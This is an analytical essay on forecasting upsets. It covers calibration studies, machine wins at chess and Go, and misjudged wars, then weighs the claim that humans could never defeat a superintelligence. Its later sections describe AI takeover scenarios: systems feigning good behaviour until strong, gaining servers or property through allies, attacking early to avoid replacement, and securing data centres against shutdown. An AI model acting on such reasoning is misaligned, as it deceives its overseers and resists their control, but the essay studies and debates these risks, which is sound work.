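The analysts' scale had no step at 0.8%, so Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each corrected figure to the nearest step. Forecasts of 10% became 0, and forecasts of 90% became 100%. The typical error rose only from 4.2 to 4.6 percentage points, but the rounding replaced a chance of one in 127 with "never". That difference barely affects ordinary measures of calibration, although it would decide whether a bet on an upset at 500 to 1 was worth making.

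The two groups may have erred in opposite directions because the Canadian analysts were writing reports for a living, while Friedman's officials were filling in a survey. Another possible reason is that the analysts wrote their own forecasts, some of which may have been easy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found underconfidence among those that the researchers could score. It found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success, since the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

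Missing forecasts might also have made the results look better than they were. About 20% of the numerical forecasts in the first study had no clear outcome, and about 16% of all forecasts used words like "could" instead of a number. Mandel and Barnes added each group back under unflattering assumptions, and the Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090 in one case and 0.097 in the other. However, many of the forecasts were about whether a government or group would do something, not about who would win if two sides fought.

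### Very small probabilities

Forecasting tournaments have produced the best evidence that some people forecast world events well. In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011 with money from the American intelligence community, thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of events, and the organisers grouped the most accurate volunteers into teams of "superforecasters". Participants as a whole were overconfident by only about three percentage points, but by more when they gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. Friedman reports that events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

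Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament organisers chose events whose chances looked, in advance, to be between 10% and 90%, so the tournaments did not test anyone on one-in-a-million events. The organisers left out questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers were replying to Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters, and his co-authors, who had called the superforecasting research a "masquerade" because it did not deal with extreme events.

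Tetlock and colleagues reply that it was never meant to, and that better forecasts of ordinary events are still useful. They concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasting methods help with extreme risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But they think Taleb cannot avoid probabilities, because anyone who wants to guard against disasters has to judge which ones are plausible enough to guard against, even if nobody writes down a number.

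Brier scoring makes the problem worse. Suppose an upset has a true chance of one in 1,000. A forecaster who always says 1% will, on average, score only 0.00008 worse than one who always says 0.1%, a gap too small to notice among the differences on ordinary questions. A forecaster who says 0% will even score better on average than the one who says 1%. Logarithmic scoring, which the article suggests for such events, applies Cromwell's rule by giving forecasters an infinite penalty if something happens after they called it impossible.

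Forecasters seem able to distinguish between some small probabilities. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Friedman, who worked on an analysis of several hundred thousand tournament forecasts, as saying that precise numbers improved accuracy most when the probabilities were very small. His example is the difference between 5% and 2%, which is easier to judge than the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

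The way a researcher asks the question also affects the answer. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an online discussion of a later tournament, an organiser said the team was surprised by how much the public's answers depended on whether the survey asked for percentages or odds, and that there was very little research on how people forecast low probabilities.

People also make mistakes when they combine small chances over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. Averaging the annual figures gives 1%, and adding them gives 100%. Averaging is the more dangerous error for a reigning champion, because even if each challenger has only a 1% chance of winning, the champion will, by the same calculation, probably lose to at least one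 of 100.

Their study scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. This is weak evidence because the samples were small and the forecasters were in a hurry, but it suggests that some knowledge remains useful over a period in which a weaker side might catch up.

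### What the public says about its own chances

In 2019, the polling company YouGov asked British adults whether they could win a point off Serena Williams, the winner of 23 Grand Slam singles titles, if they themselves were playing their very best tennis. One in eight men and 3% of women said yes. Many newspapers treated this as proof of male overconfidence.

Some overconfidence seems likely, but the poll could not measure it because nobody played Williams afterwards. The right answer also depends, more than the headlines suggested, on whether the men had a single rally or a whole match in which to win a point. The shortest possible two-set match has 48 points. If a hopeless opponent has a 2% chance of winning each point, because Williams sometimes hits the ball into the net or serves a double fault, the chance of winning at least one of the 48 is about 62%. If the chance per point is 0.5%,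 it is about 21%. The men who said yes were probably nearly all wrong about a single rally, but many of those who said no may have been wrong about a whole match, though none would have come close to winning the match itself.

In 2021, YouGov asked Americans which animals they could beat in a fight without a weapon.

| Animal | Share who said they could beat it |
|---|---|
| Rat | 72% |
| Goose | 61% |
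| Medium-sized dog | 49% |
| Large dog | 23% |
| Chimpanzee | 17% |
| Lion | 8% |
| Grizzly bear | 6% |

The ranking is sensible, so most respondents were not ticking boxes at random. Many of the 6% who chose the grizzly bear may have been joking or made a mistake, since a few per cent of people give absurd answers for these reasons in most online polls. More than a quarter did not claim they could beat a rat. Some may have been underconfident, while others may have disliked the idea of hurting it or wondered what counted as beating it.

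Neither poll asked for a probability. "Yes" might mean "probably" or "it could happen", so two people with the same opinion could give opposite answers. Polls like these show which opponents people fear and how answers differ between groups, but finding out how often forecasts are wrong requires someone to record the result. Before an amateur played Stockfish at queen odds, for example, a reader's forecast gave him far too little chance.

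### Machines against human champions

A forecaster who judges the current strength gap correctly can still be wrong about the future, because the weaker side can improve. Computer chess is the best-documented example. In 1958, the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. They were about 30 years too early. In 1968, David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, losing one game to the program he played that year, but Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

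Levy could be proved right because he had put a date on his "never". In 1988 Kasparov also gave a date, but computers began beating grandmasters much sooner than he expected. Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen that November, and its successor, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov himself in a match in 1997.

Simple extrapolation would have done better than Kasparov's judgment. A leading program of the late 1960s played at a rating of roughly 1500, and Deep Thought played at about 2550 in 1988, a gain of around 50 points a year. At that rate, a program would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2800 in 1993, four years before he lost the match. On the logistic curve, a player rated 1500 scores about one point in 1,800 games against a player rated 2800, which fairly described the old programs' chances but could not be used to predict their successors'.

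Forecasts about Go failed in a similar way. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. It took 19 years. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, said he did not like making predictions but guessed that it would take about ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players less than two years later. Coulom was an expert in the existing methods, but AlphaGo combined them with deep neural networks that were much better at judging positions.

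Before his match against AlphaGo in March 2016, Lee Sedol, the South Korean winner of 18 international titles, predicted that he would win 5–0, or perhaps 4–1. He had studied AlphaGo's games from the previous October, when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and had good reason to think he could beat the program that played them. But AlphaGo had kept training for five months. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Fan at 3144 and the version that played Lee at 3739. On the logistic curve, the older version would score about 3% against the newer one. Shortly before the match, Lee heard more about how the program worked and became less sure of winning every game.

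Lee Sedol lost the first three games to AlphaGo, and with them the match. Three losses alone are very little evidence that no human could beat it. After them, the rule of succession gives the loser a 20% chance in the next game, and the method behind the rule of three rules out only chances above 63%. The case for "never" rested mostly on how well AlphaGo had played.

Lee won game four. His 78th move, a wedge in the centre of the board, surprised the commentators, and AlphaGo had not predicted it. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and did not detect the problem until around move 87. Later analysis suggested that the right reply would have defeated Lee's wedge.

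The win did not show that people could keep up with the program. Lee lost game five, and in early 2017 a stronger version won 60 online games against top professionals and lost none. Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, had said during Lee's match that AlphaGo might beat Lee but could not beat him. He lost to it 3–0 in May 2017, as most Go players by then expected.

More recently, machines succeeded in a mathematics competition sooner than forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about technology and threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. Four of these are about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice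 exams in many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Chance according to superforecasters | Chance according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Level reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise at 2.3% proves little, since a calibrated forecaster will have about one for every 43 such forecasts. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who underestimated that would probably be wrong four times. If we treat the outcomes as independent, the chance of all four happening is about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts', but both are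 too low because the outcomes were linked. The same kind of shared error made the reader's chess forecasts fail together.

Two well-known writers on AI had also estimated the chance that a machine would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two if their figures were close to those limits. It would take many more such bets to show who forecasts better.

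The forecasters in the 2022 tournament sometimes overestimated change. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but machines actually removed 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who says "never" to every proposed upset will therefore often have a good record for a few years, until one of the weaker sides improves quickly.

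Weaker players can also gain strength by working together. In spring 2025, more than 143,000 people played a single game against Magnus Carlsen on chess.com, voting on each move, with a day for each. Chess.com expected Carlsen to win comfortably, which was reasonable because Kasparov had won a similar game in 1999 and the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had won one in 2024. The game ended in a draw. A crowd with a day per move is much stronger than its average member, and nobody could check that every voter obeyed the ban on computer help.

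### Afghanistan, Ukraine and Iraq

On 8 July 2021, with American troops leaving Afghanistan, President Joe Biden said it was highly unlikely that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. He pointed out that the government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban fighters. According to news reports, American intelligence agencies had concluded in June that the government might fall within six months of the withdrawal. Around 11 August, officials said Kabul could fall within 90 days. The Taliban entered the city on 15 August.

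The headcount was misleading because it included police and soldiers who existed only on the payroll. The army also relied on American air support and on foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying. As both left, many units decided that the war was lost and surrendered without a fight. Each surrender made the next one more likely, so a forecast that treated the fall of each province as an independent event would have predicted far too slow a collapse.

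Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, had come closer in January 2021. He compared the two sides' size, money and equipment, outside support, cohesion, and skill in using their forces, and concluded that the Taliban would have a slight military advantage once the Americans left, which would probably grow. He was right about which side would have the advantage because he did not measure strength by headcount alone, though he did not predict the speed of the collapse.

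Six months after the fall of Kabul, the same intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in Ukraine. They correctly warned that Russia would invade. But in early February 2022, according to reports of a closed briefing, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The invasion began on 24 February, and by early April the Russian army had withdrawn from the area around the capital. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this a bad assessment on his part.

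Forecasters misjudged more than the will to fight. In a 2024 study of the failure for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien found that a small group of analysts who knew the Russian military well had overrated it and paid much less attention to Ukraine's. The analysts had good information on Russian weapons and modernisation plans, but less on whether the army could carry out a complicated invasion. They were also very confident, and few people outside the group challenged them.

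Luck may have mattered as well. On the first day, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, where they hoped to fly in reinforcements, but Ukrainian resistance prevented this. If the airport had been usable in the first hours, the forecast of 72 hours might look less foolish today, though Russia would still have had to hold a city of three million people. A single outcome cannot show how likely it was beforehand. Friedman gives the example of a general who predicts a 70% chance of victory and loses. Nobody can tell from one battle whether the general was wrong or unlucky.

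Before the Gulf War, many people overrated the weaker side. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and had fought Iran for eight years. In January 1991, Senator Edward Kennedy, who opposed the war, warned of at least 3,000 American casualties a week, including 700 dead. At that rate, about 4,200 Americans would have died in the six weeks of fighting. About 150 were killed in action, and the ground campaign lasted 100 hours.

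Saddam Hussein had made his own forecast in July 1990, when, according to an Iraqi transcript, he told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He was counting on Iraq being more willing than the United States to bear losses, an advantage that had helped North Vietnam. He may have been right about American public opinion, but his army could not inflict nearly that many losses. It had nowhere to hide from aircraft in the open desert, and its tank crews often could not see the American tanks firing at them.

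Twelve years later, the former American official Ken Adelman's forecast that Iraq would be a "cakewalk" proved right about the invasion but wrong about the occupation. American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, after three weeks, with few losses, as he and many others had expected. But the government had also assumed that it could easily stabilise the country afterwards. Friedman gives this as an example of a major decision based on intuition, because senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. American troops then spent years fighting an insurgency.

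### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Lists of bad predictions include Hut's estimate that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go and the warning that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but they leave out thousands of correct predictions that a local team would lose to a national champion. Suppose experts make 10,000 forecasts with 99% confidence and are perfectly calibrated. About 100 of the forecasts will fail, and a reader who saw only those would wrongly conclude that the experts were overconfident. To judge them fairly, the reader would also need to know about the other 9,900.

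Correct forecasts of easy wins seldom attract attention, even when the contest is famous. Most observers correctly expected AlphaGo to beat Ke Jie and the United States to defeat Iraq's army in 2003. In the men's college basketball tournament, top seeds have beaten lowest seeds 158 times and lost twice, and people mostly remember the two losses.

The bias can also work in the other direction. Friedman cites Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for judgments that look wise afterwards and explain away those that do not. This is easy when the forecast contained no number. Biden's "highly unlikely" could have meant 20% or 1%, and the fall of Kabul is 20 times stronger evidence against a forecaster who meant 1% than against one who meant 20%.

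## The claim that humans could never beat a superintelligence

Nobody can check the claim that humans could never beat a superintelligence against what happened, as they can with old forecasts about chess or war, because no such machine has ever fought humanity. The claim rests instead on an argument that humanity would be as hopeless against a superintelligence as a club player is against Stockfish. Nearly all the argument's premises are empirical, and chess is good evidence for only some of them. Even if the claim is true, how dangerous AI is also depends on whether anyone will build such a machine and whether it would come into conflict with people.

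### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Karnofsky claim

In Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), Mr Humman loses at chess to an International Master, then denies that anything could be smarter than a human. He says that calling a machine superintelligent is like claiming that the master could beat him in every single game. Tessa, a young woman who had offered him a bet, doubts that an alien mind would need to win every mental contest against every human to take over the world. She would also bet on the master to beat Humman "as close to every time as makes no difference". Other masters might find weaknesses in the master's play, but that doesn't mean Humman could.

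This is not a literal "never", only a claim that the weaker side's chance is too small to matter.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their chapter on a fight between such a machine and humanity is titled "We'd Lose".

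Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes much less intelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He doesn't discuss why AI systems might attack, only whether they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if they did. He thinks they could, even if each were only about as capable as a person, because there could be so many of them. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more. The estimate is very rough because it comes from a model of a system that did not yet exist. Karnofsky's AI systems would win through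 resources, rather than mainly through skill as Yudkowsky's would.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky thinks he can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would make the same guess about either player's next move. Yet he expects the game to end in one of the many positions that are wins for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will arrive.

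The visitor has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city. In a conflict with a superintelligence, we assume the goal, and skill at planning is part of the definition. The equivalent of knowing the city is harder to assume, because that knowledge depends on both the driver and the city. A superb driver who arrived yesterday without a map might not get him there in time. Kasparov had played thousands of games of chess, but a superintelligence would have no record of fighting humanity.

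A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out a difference between predicting that Kasparov will win and predicting that a pinball will reach the bottom of the machine, even though nobody can predict its bounces. Someone who knows the probabilities of each bounce can work out that the ball will get there, but someone who has probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves still can't predict the result, because Yudkowsky's own probabilities are the same for Mr. G's moves. The prediction comes from knowing how strong Kasparov is, which people know from his results.

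*The way AGI wins could look very stupid* states a related idea, Vinge's principle, which holds that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. The essay suggests that a winning plan might look absurd, such as a phone call about free mayonnaise that ends with a cult breaking into a Mexican armoury. One reader objected that the best chess programs no longer play ugly moves, and expected superior plans to look elegant. Others pointed to speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible, which can look insane to ordinary players.

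Vinge's principle makes the claim harder to test. A flaw in one proposed plan doesn't refute the claim, since the machine might find a better plan. Defenders can't produce the plan the machine would actually use, so they need other evidence that it would be strong in this particular contest.

### The argument as a list of premises

The argument has five steps.

1. A machine could be far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion. (Empirical)
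2. The gap could be as wide as the one between a club player and Stockfish. (Empirical)
3. In a conflict over control of the world, ability at these tasks would largely decide the outcome. (Empirical)
4. Humanity's head start in people, money, weapons and control of the machine's hardware would not make up for the gap. (Empirical)
5. A side that is far better than its opponent at winning a given contest will almost certainly win it, whether or not anyone can foresee how. (True almost by definition)

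Therefore humans would almost certainly lose such a conflict.

If premise 1 or 2 is false, the contest never takes place, so how confident we can be in the conclusion depends on premises 3 and 4. To apply the model-error formula with invented numbers, suppose each of these premises independently has a 95% chance of being true, and humans have an even chance of winning if either is false. Their overall chance of winning is then about 5%, even if they would be certain to lose when both premises are true.

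Mr Humman rejects premise 1 because he believes that language and abstract thought put humans in the top tier of possible minds, alongside any aliens. Tessa replies that the human brain runs on 20 watts and its size is limited by the width of a woman's hips, while a machine could fill a large building and use nuclear power. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are the best thinkers physics allows, but it doesn't show how much a better thinker could achieve.

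*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two reasons a superintelligence might do little better than humans at a task. The task, like noughts and crosses, may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

### The world is less predictable than a chessboard

Both players in chess see the whole board and know all the rules, but Heninger and Johnson argue that some things in the real world are unpredictable for any intelligence because they are chaotic, meaning small errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guessing from the historical record. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.

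They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But they add that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. In *The Structure of Opacity* (2025, last edited May 2026), rfarell also argues against the idea that a powerful enough mind could answer any question, but accepts that it would be much better than people at finding patterns and designing experiments.

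These limits apply to forecasting, but an agent can also watch what happens and correct its course, as a sailor does without knowing next week's wind. It can choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, and it doesn't need to predict what any particular person will do. Suppose a machine asks 10,000 people for help and each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing. It can expect about ten allies, and the chance of getting none is about one in 22,000. Chaos therefore makes precise control of one chosen person doubtful, but it is weak evidence that a machine could not find helpers. People can also watch and adjust, so both sides have this flexibility.

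Defenders also argue that a wider choice of moves helps the more capable side. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, argues that someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling by evaporating water, by analogy with sweat, but would dismiss the design of an air conditioner as meaningless because nobody then knew how pressure affects heat. He adds that people know all the rules of Go but not those of the human brain, so the brain should leave even more room than Go for moves that people don't understand when they see them.

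Evidence from games partly supports this, since chess allows much larger gaps in strength than noughts and crosses. But more options can also mean more luck and hidden information, and the weaker side gets new options too. Wars offer far more choices than chess and produce far more upsets. The air conditioner is the product of nine centuries of accumulated knowledge, and the cleverest person alive in 1050 could not have built one by thinking alone. The example therefore shows the power of better science, which a superintelligence would still have to acquire.

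In Yudkowsky's story, Humman and Tessa disagree about how fast it could do so. Humman says that scientific progress will need as many experiments as before, and people to do them. Tessa replies that the program AlphaFold 3 predicts protein shapes that researchers once had to work out slowly in the laboratory. She adds that an AI model designed viruses to infect bacteria, and some of them worked on the first try. Her examples show that computation can replace some experiments, but they come from a field with a great deal of existing data and don't show that a new weapon would work without testing.

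### Humans start with more resources

A weaker player with a large enough material advantage can beat a much more skilful one. In titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an amateur won games with an extra queen. Humans would also start with an advantage over a new AI system, because they have factories, armies and the power switches, and it would own nothing.

The usual reply is that a capable opponent would not start the fight in that position. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time while companies, which profit from using them, make more of them. The systems would resemble a population that avoids hopeless local uprisings and waits for a real chance to overthrow the government. To avoid a shutdown, they would need property where they could safely run computers and build equipment. Human allies might rent it for them, or the systems might use a company's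 servers while appearing to work for the company.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars can break out quickly despite them. He doesn't think competition between companies or governments would help much either. If the AI systems on all sides cooperated, the outcome would depend on their total strength compared with humanity's.

But waiting is risky for a machine if its developers might replace it with one that has different goals. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of winning if it attacked now and a 90% chance if it waited until it was ready. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of being replaced first is below about 89%. A machine that expected a rival to replace it within months might therefore attack before it was ready. If it failed, the attempt would alert people and make later attacks harder.

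Karnofsky's reply makes the handicap less reassuring, but it also limits the claim. If the machine has to wait until it is strong enough, "never" would apply only from that point, and humans could still win before then if they recognised the danger and acted.

### Strong systems can have serious flaws

Critics often point to flaws like the one the KataGo adversary found. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* accepts that such flaws exist but denies that they would save humanity. It describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule, which applies after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Despite this flaw, Stockfish still beats every human. A reader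 added that the developers have not made the flaw a priority because such positions are rare and fixing it has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

A flaw therefore helps only opponents who can find it and create the situation where it matters. The KataGo adversary did so by training for a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Humanity might have only one war, against a machine that could learn from its mistakes. But the machine's developers would have copies of it before any conflict and could search them for weaknesses as often as they liked. It is unknown whether those weaknesses would still exist when war came, or be useful in fighting it.

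Yudkowsky revised his opinion during Lee Sedol's match. After AlphaGo's second win, he wrote in an article that the program might be so far ahead that professionals could not see their champion losing. When Lee won game four, Yudkowsky added a note admitting that the result had surprised him and partly invalidated the article. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a program is superhuman in some respects but a person can still learn to beat it, and wrote that this window may be wider than he had thought. In chess, it lasted roughly a decade after Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

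How long such a period would last for a general AI system is a separate question. Yudkowsky thinks it would occur only if the system had little or no ability to improve itself. During this period, humans would sometimes beat a machine that was already stronger in most respects, so "never" is much harder to defend for such a machine than for one as far ahead of humans as Stockfish is now.

### Cats, emus and the size of the gap

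A more intelligent agent often fails to control a less intelligent one. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gives the example of Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was almost completely paralysed and could not have forced it in. Cegłowski's other example is the Australian army's 1932 campaign against emus. The soldiers had machine guns, but the birds scattered and most of them survived.

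MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered Cegłowski's talk point by point. The most common reply to examples like these is about the size of the gap in intelligence. In a reader discussion at The Argument, an online magazine, one person wrote that people differ too little in intelligence to show its full effect, although more intelligent people do tend to get more of what they want. Another had argued that some gaps matter a great deal while others of the same size do not. If so, defenders of the claim need an argument about humans and superintelligence specifically.

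The size of the gap cannot fully answer Cegłowski, because the gap between Hawking and a cat was enormous. Hawking lacked a way to act on his ideas without help. With an assistant and some food, he could probably have got the cat into the carrier. The emus did worse once the Australian government relied on bounties instead of soldiers, and hunters claimed bounties for about 57,000 birds in six months of 1934. These cases support the objection that intelligence needs suitable means. They are weaker evidence that the less intelligent side can win, since the emus survived but never gained control of the farms.

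### Conflicts in which both sides can lose

Unlike chess, most real disputes leave room for a compromise, and the more able side does not always get the better of it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 why animals often avoid fighting to the death. In their Hawk-Dove game, hawks fight for a prize and doves give way. If the harm from losing a fight is four times the value of the prize, the population settles at one hawk for every three doves, so only one encounter in 16 leads to a fight.

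A less intelligent player can even win such a contest by making a commitment it cannot reverse. If two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, however clever he is. Humans might similarly threaten to destroy the data centres that a machine depends on. The threat would work only if people could carry it out and the machine still needed those data centres, so the machine has another reason to secure its own supplies first.

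Humman relies on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which explains how a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at making everything. In Tessa's example, a poor country needs an hour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while a rich one needs two minutes for a sausage and one minute for a bun. If they trade one bun for one sausage, the rich country gets a sausage for one minute's work instead of two, and the poor country gets a bun for one hour's work instead of two.

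Both sides gain from trade, but Ricardo's law does not guarantee a decent wage. A worker in the poor country earns one bun an hour, which the rich country can make in a minute. If the rich country could produce more than that on the land that feeds the worker, it would profit more by taking the land. Tessa imagines modern Russia finding a portal to a parallel Earth where only hunter-gatherers live. She says Russia would make money faster by driving them off the land than by trading with them, unless it cared about something besides wealth. So trade may keep the peace while people are useful or the machine cares about them, but Ricardo's law does not show that either will continue.

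Several readers complained that Humman was a caricature and that nobody influential in AI reasons as he does. One wrote that the real disputes are about things like how quickly AI-assisted research will speed up, and expected people to keep a comparative advantage for years or decades. Another answered the general complaint with a link to an argument from comparative advantage that they attributed to people at DeepMind. Humman's argument about trade is apparently not rare, though few people may share his belief that he is in the top tier.

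### Whether the machine is built, whether it fights and who wins

Arguments about superintelligence often mix up three questions: whether a machine so far ahead of humans will exist, whether it would come into conflict with them, and who would win. The chance that humans lose such a conflict is a product:

P(humans lose) = P(gap) × P(conflict | gap) × P(loss | gap and conflict)

The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how much the total can vary among people who agree that humans would almost certainly lose a fight.

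| Chance that the gap arises | Chance of conflict if it does | Chance that humans lose the conflict | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 99.9999% | 10% |

Raising the third column from 99% to 99.9999% barely changes the result, although much of the dispute about "never" is over that difference. Confidence that humans would win has a much larger effect, because someone who gives the machine a 1% chance of winning cannot put the overall figure above 1%, whatever they believe about the other two questions.

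The calculation treats the danger as a single event. If people build 20 such machines and each independently has a 5% chance of starting a conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is 64%. That chance could be much lower if the machines are so alike that they either all turn hostile or all remain peaceful.

Recent critics have mostly attacked the first two probabilities. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and calls this their strongest argument. The reviewer wishes they had done far more to spell out and defend their other assumptions, but isn't confident that those assumptions are wrong.

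The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, objects to assuming that superintelligence will exist. He says nobody knows how to make current AI systems capable of building cutting-edge new ones on their own, and he compares worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks before there is convincing evidence that cloned dinosaurs are close. He supported this by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations, which is no longer a fair description of them. His objection is about whether superintelligence will arise and has no bearing on whether humans could beat it.

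*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. It argues that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If that is right, the question of who would win a war between humans and AI has little relevance, because AI would be a tool rather than an opponent.

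Karnofsky writes that people don't usually keep things around that could end civilisation if they "tried", so anyone who plans to build one should have to explain why it would not be dangerous. He would demand this explanation without waiting for an estimate of how likely a conflict is. The demand is sensible, but it leaves that probability unknown.

### Games, wars, species and conquests

Nobody has a base rate for wars against superintelligences, so people borrow one from contests that seem similar. Their estimate depends heavily on which contests they choose as the reference class.

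| Reference class | What usually happens at a large gap | Main reason it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go against computers | The weaker side almost never wins from an equal start | The rules are fixed, and humans would start with more resources |
| Wars between unequal states | The weaker side wins more than a quarter of the time | Many stronger sides could give up and go home |
| Humans and other species | No other species has taken control from humans, but many survive | No animal designed its human opponents or controlled their power supply |
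| Conquests by technologically superior peoples | A small force sometimes conquers a much larger population | The invaders often had local allies and the help of disease |

Comparing the conflict to a war gives humanity the best odds, but those odds are probably too high, because a machine that wanted the Earth's resources for itself might have no reason to give up. The comparison would be fairer if the machine's aim were limited.

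Comparisons with other species depend heavily on what counts as losing. Chimpanzees have no prospect of overthrowing humanity, and people have driven many species to extinction without trying. But rats and mosquitoes thrive despite great efforts to get rid of them. These comparisons make losing control look very likely and extinction much less certain. Humans might not survive as rats have, though, because they breed more slowly and need far more land and food.

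The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that superior numbers can fail to protect a population. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with only a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521, though he had tens of thousands of indigenous allies and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Karnofsky's scenario also involves human allies and possibly biological weapons, so the allies and the smallpox are not reasons to dismiss the comparison. But better weapons did not guarantee conquest. The Mapuche in southern Chile remained largely independent of Spain for more than two centuries. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, as are famous failed forecasts.

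In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI argued that patterns of past error are a poor guide when better evidence is available. Many people had wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI said the way to win such bets was to study the physics and engineering. That is good advice for judging what a machine could build, but it is harder to follow for a whole war, which is harder to test in advance than an aircraft. The Wrights could test their wings in a wind tunnel and practise with gliders before they tried to fly with an engine.
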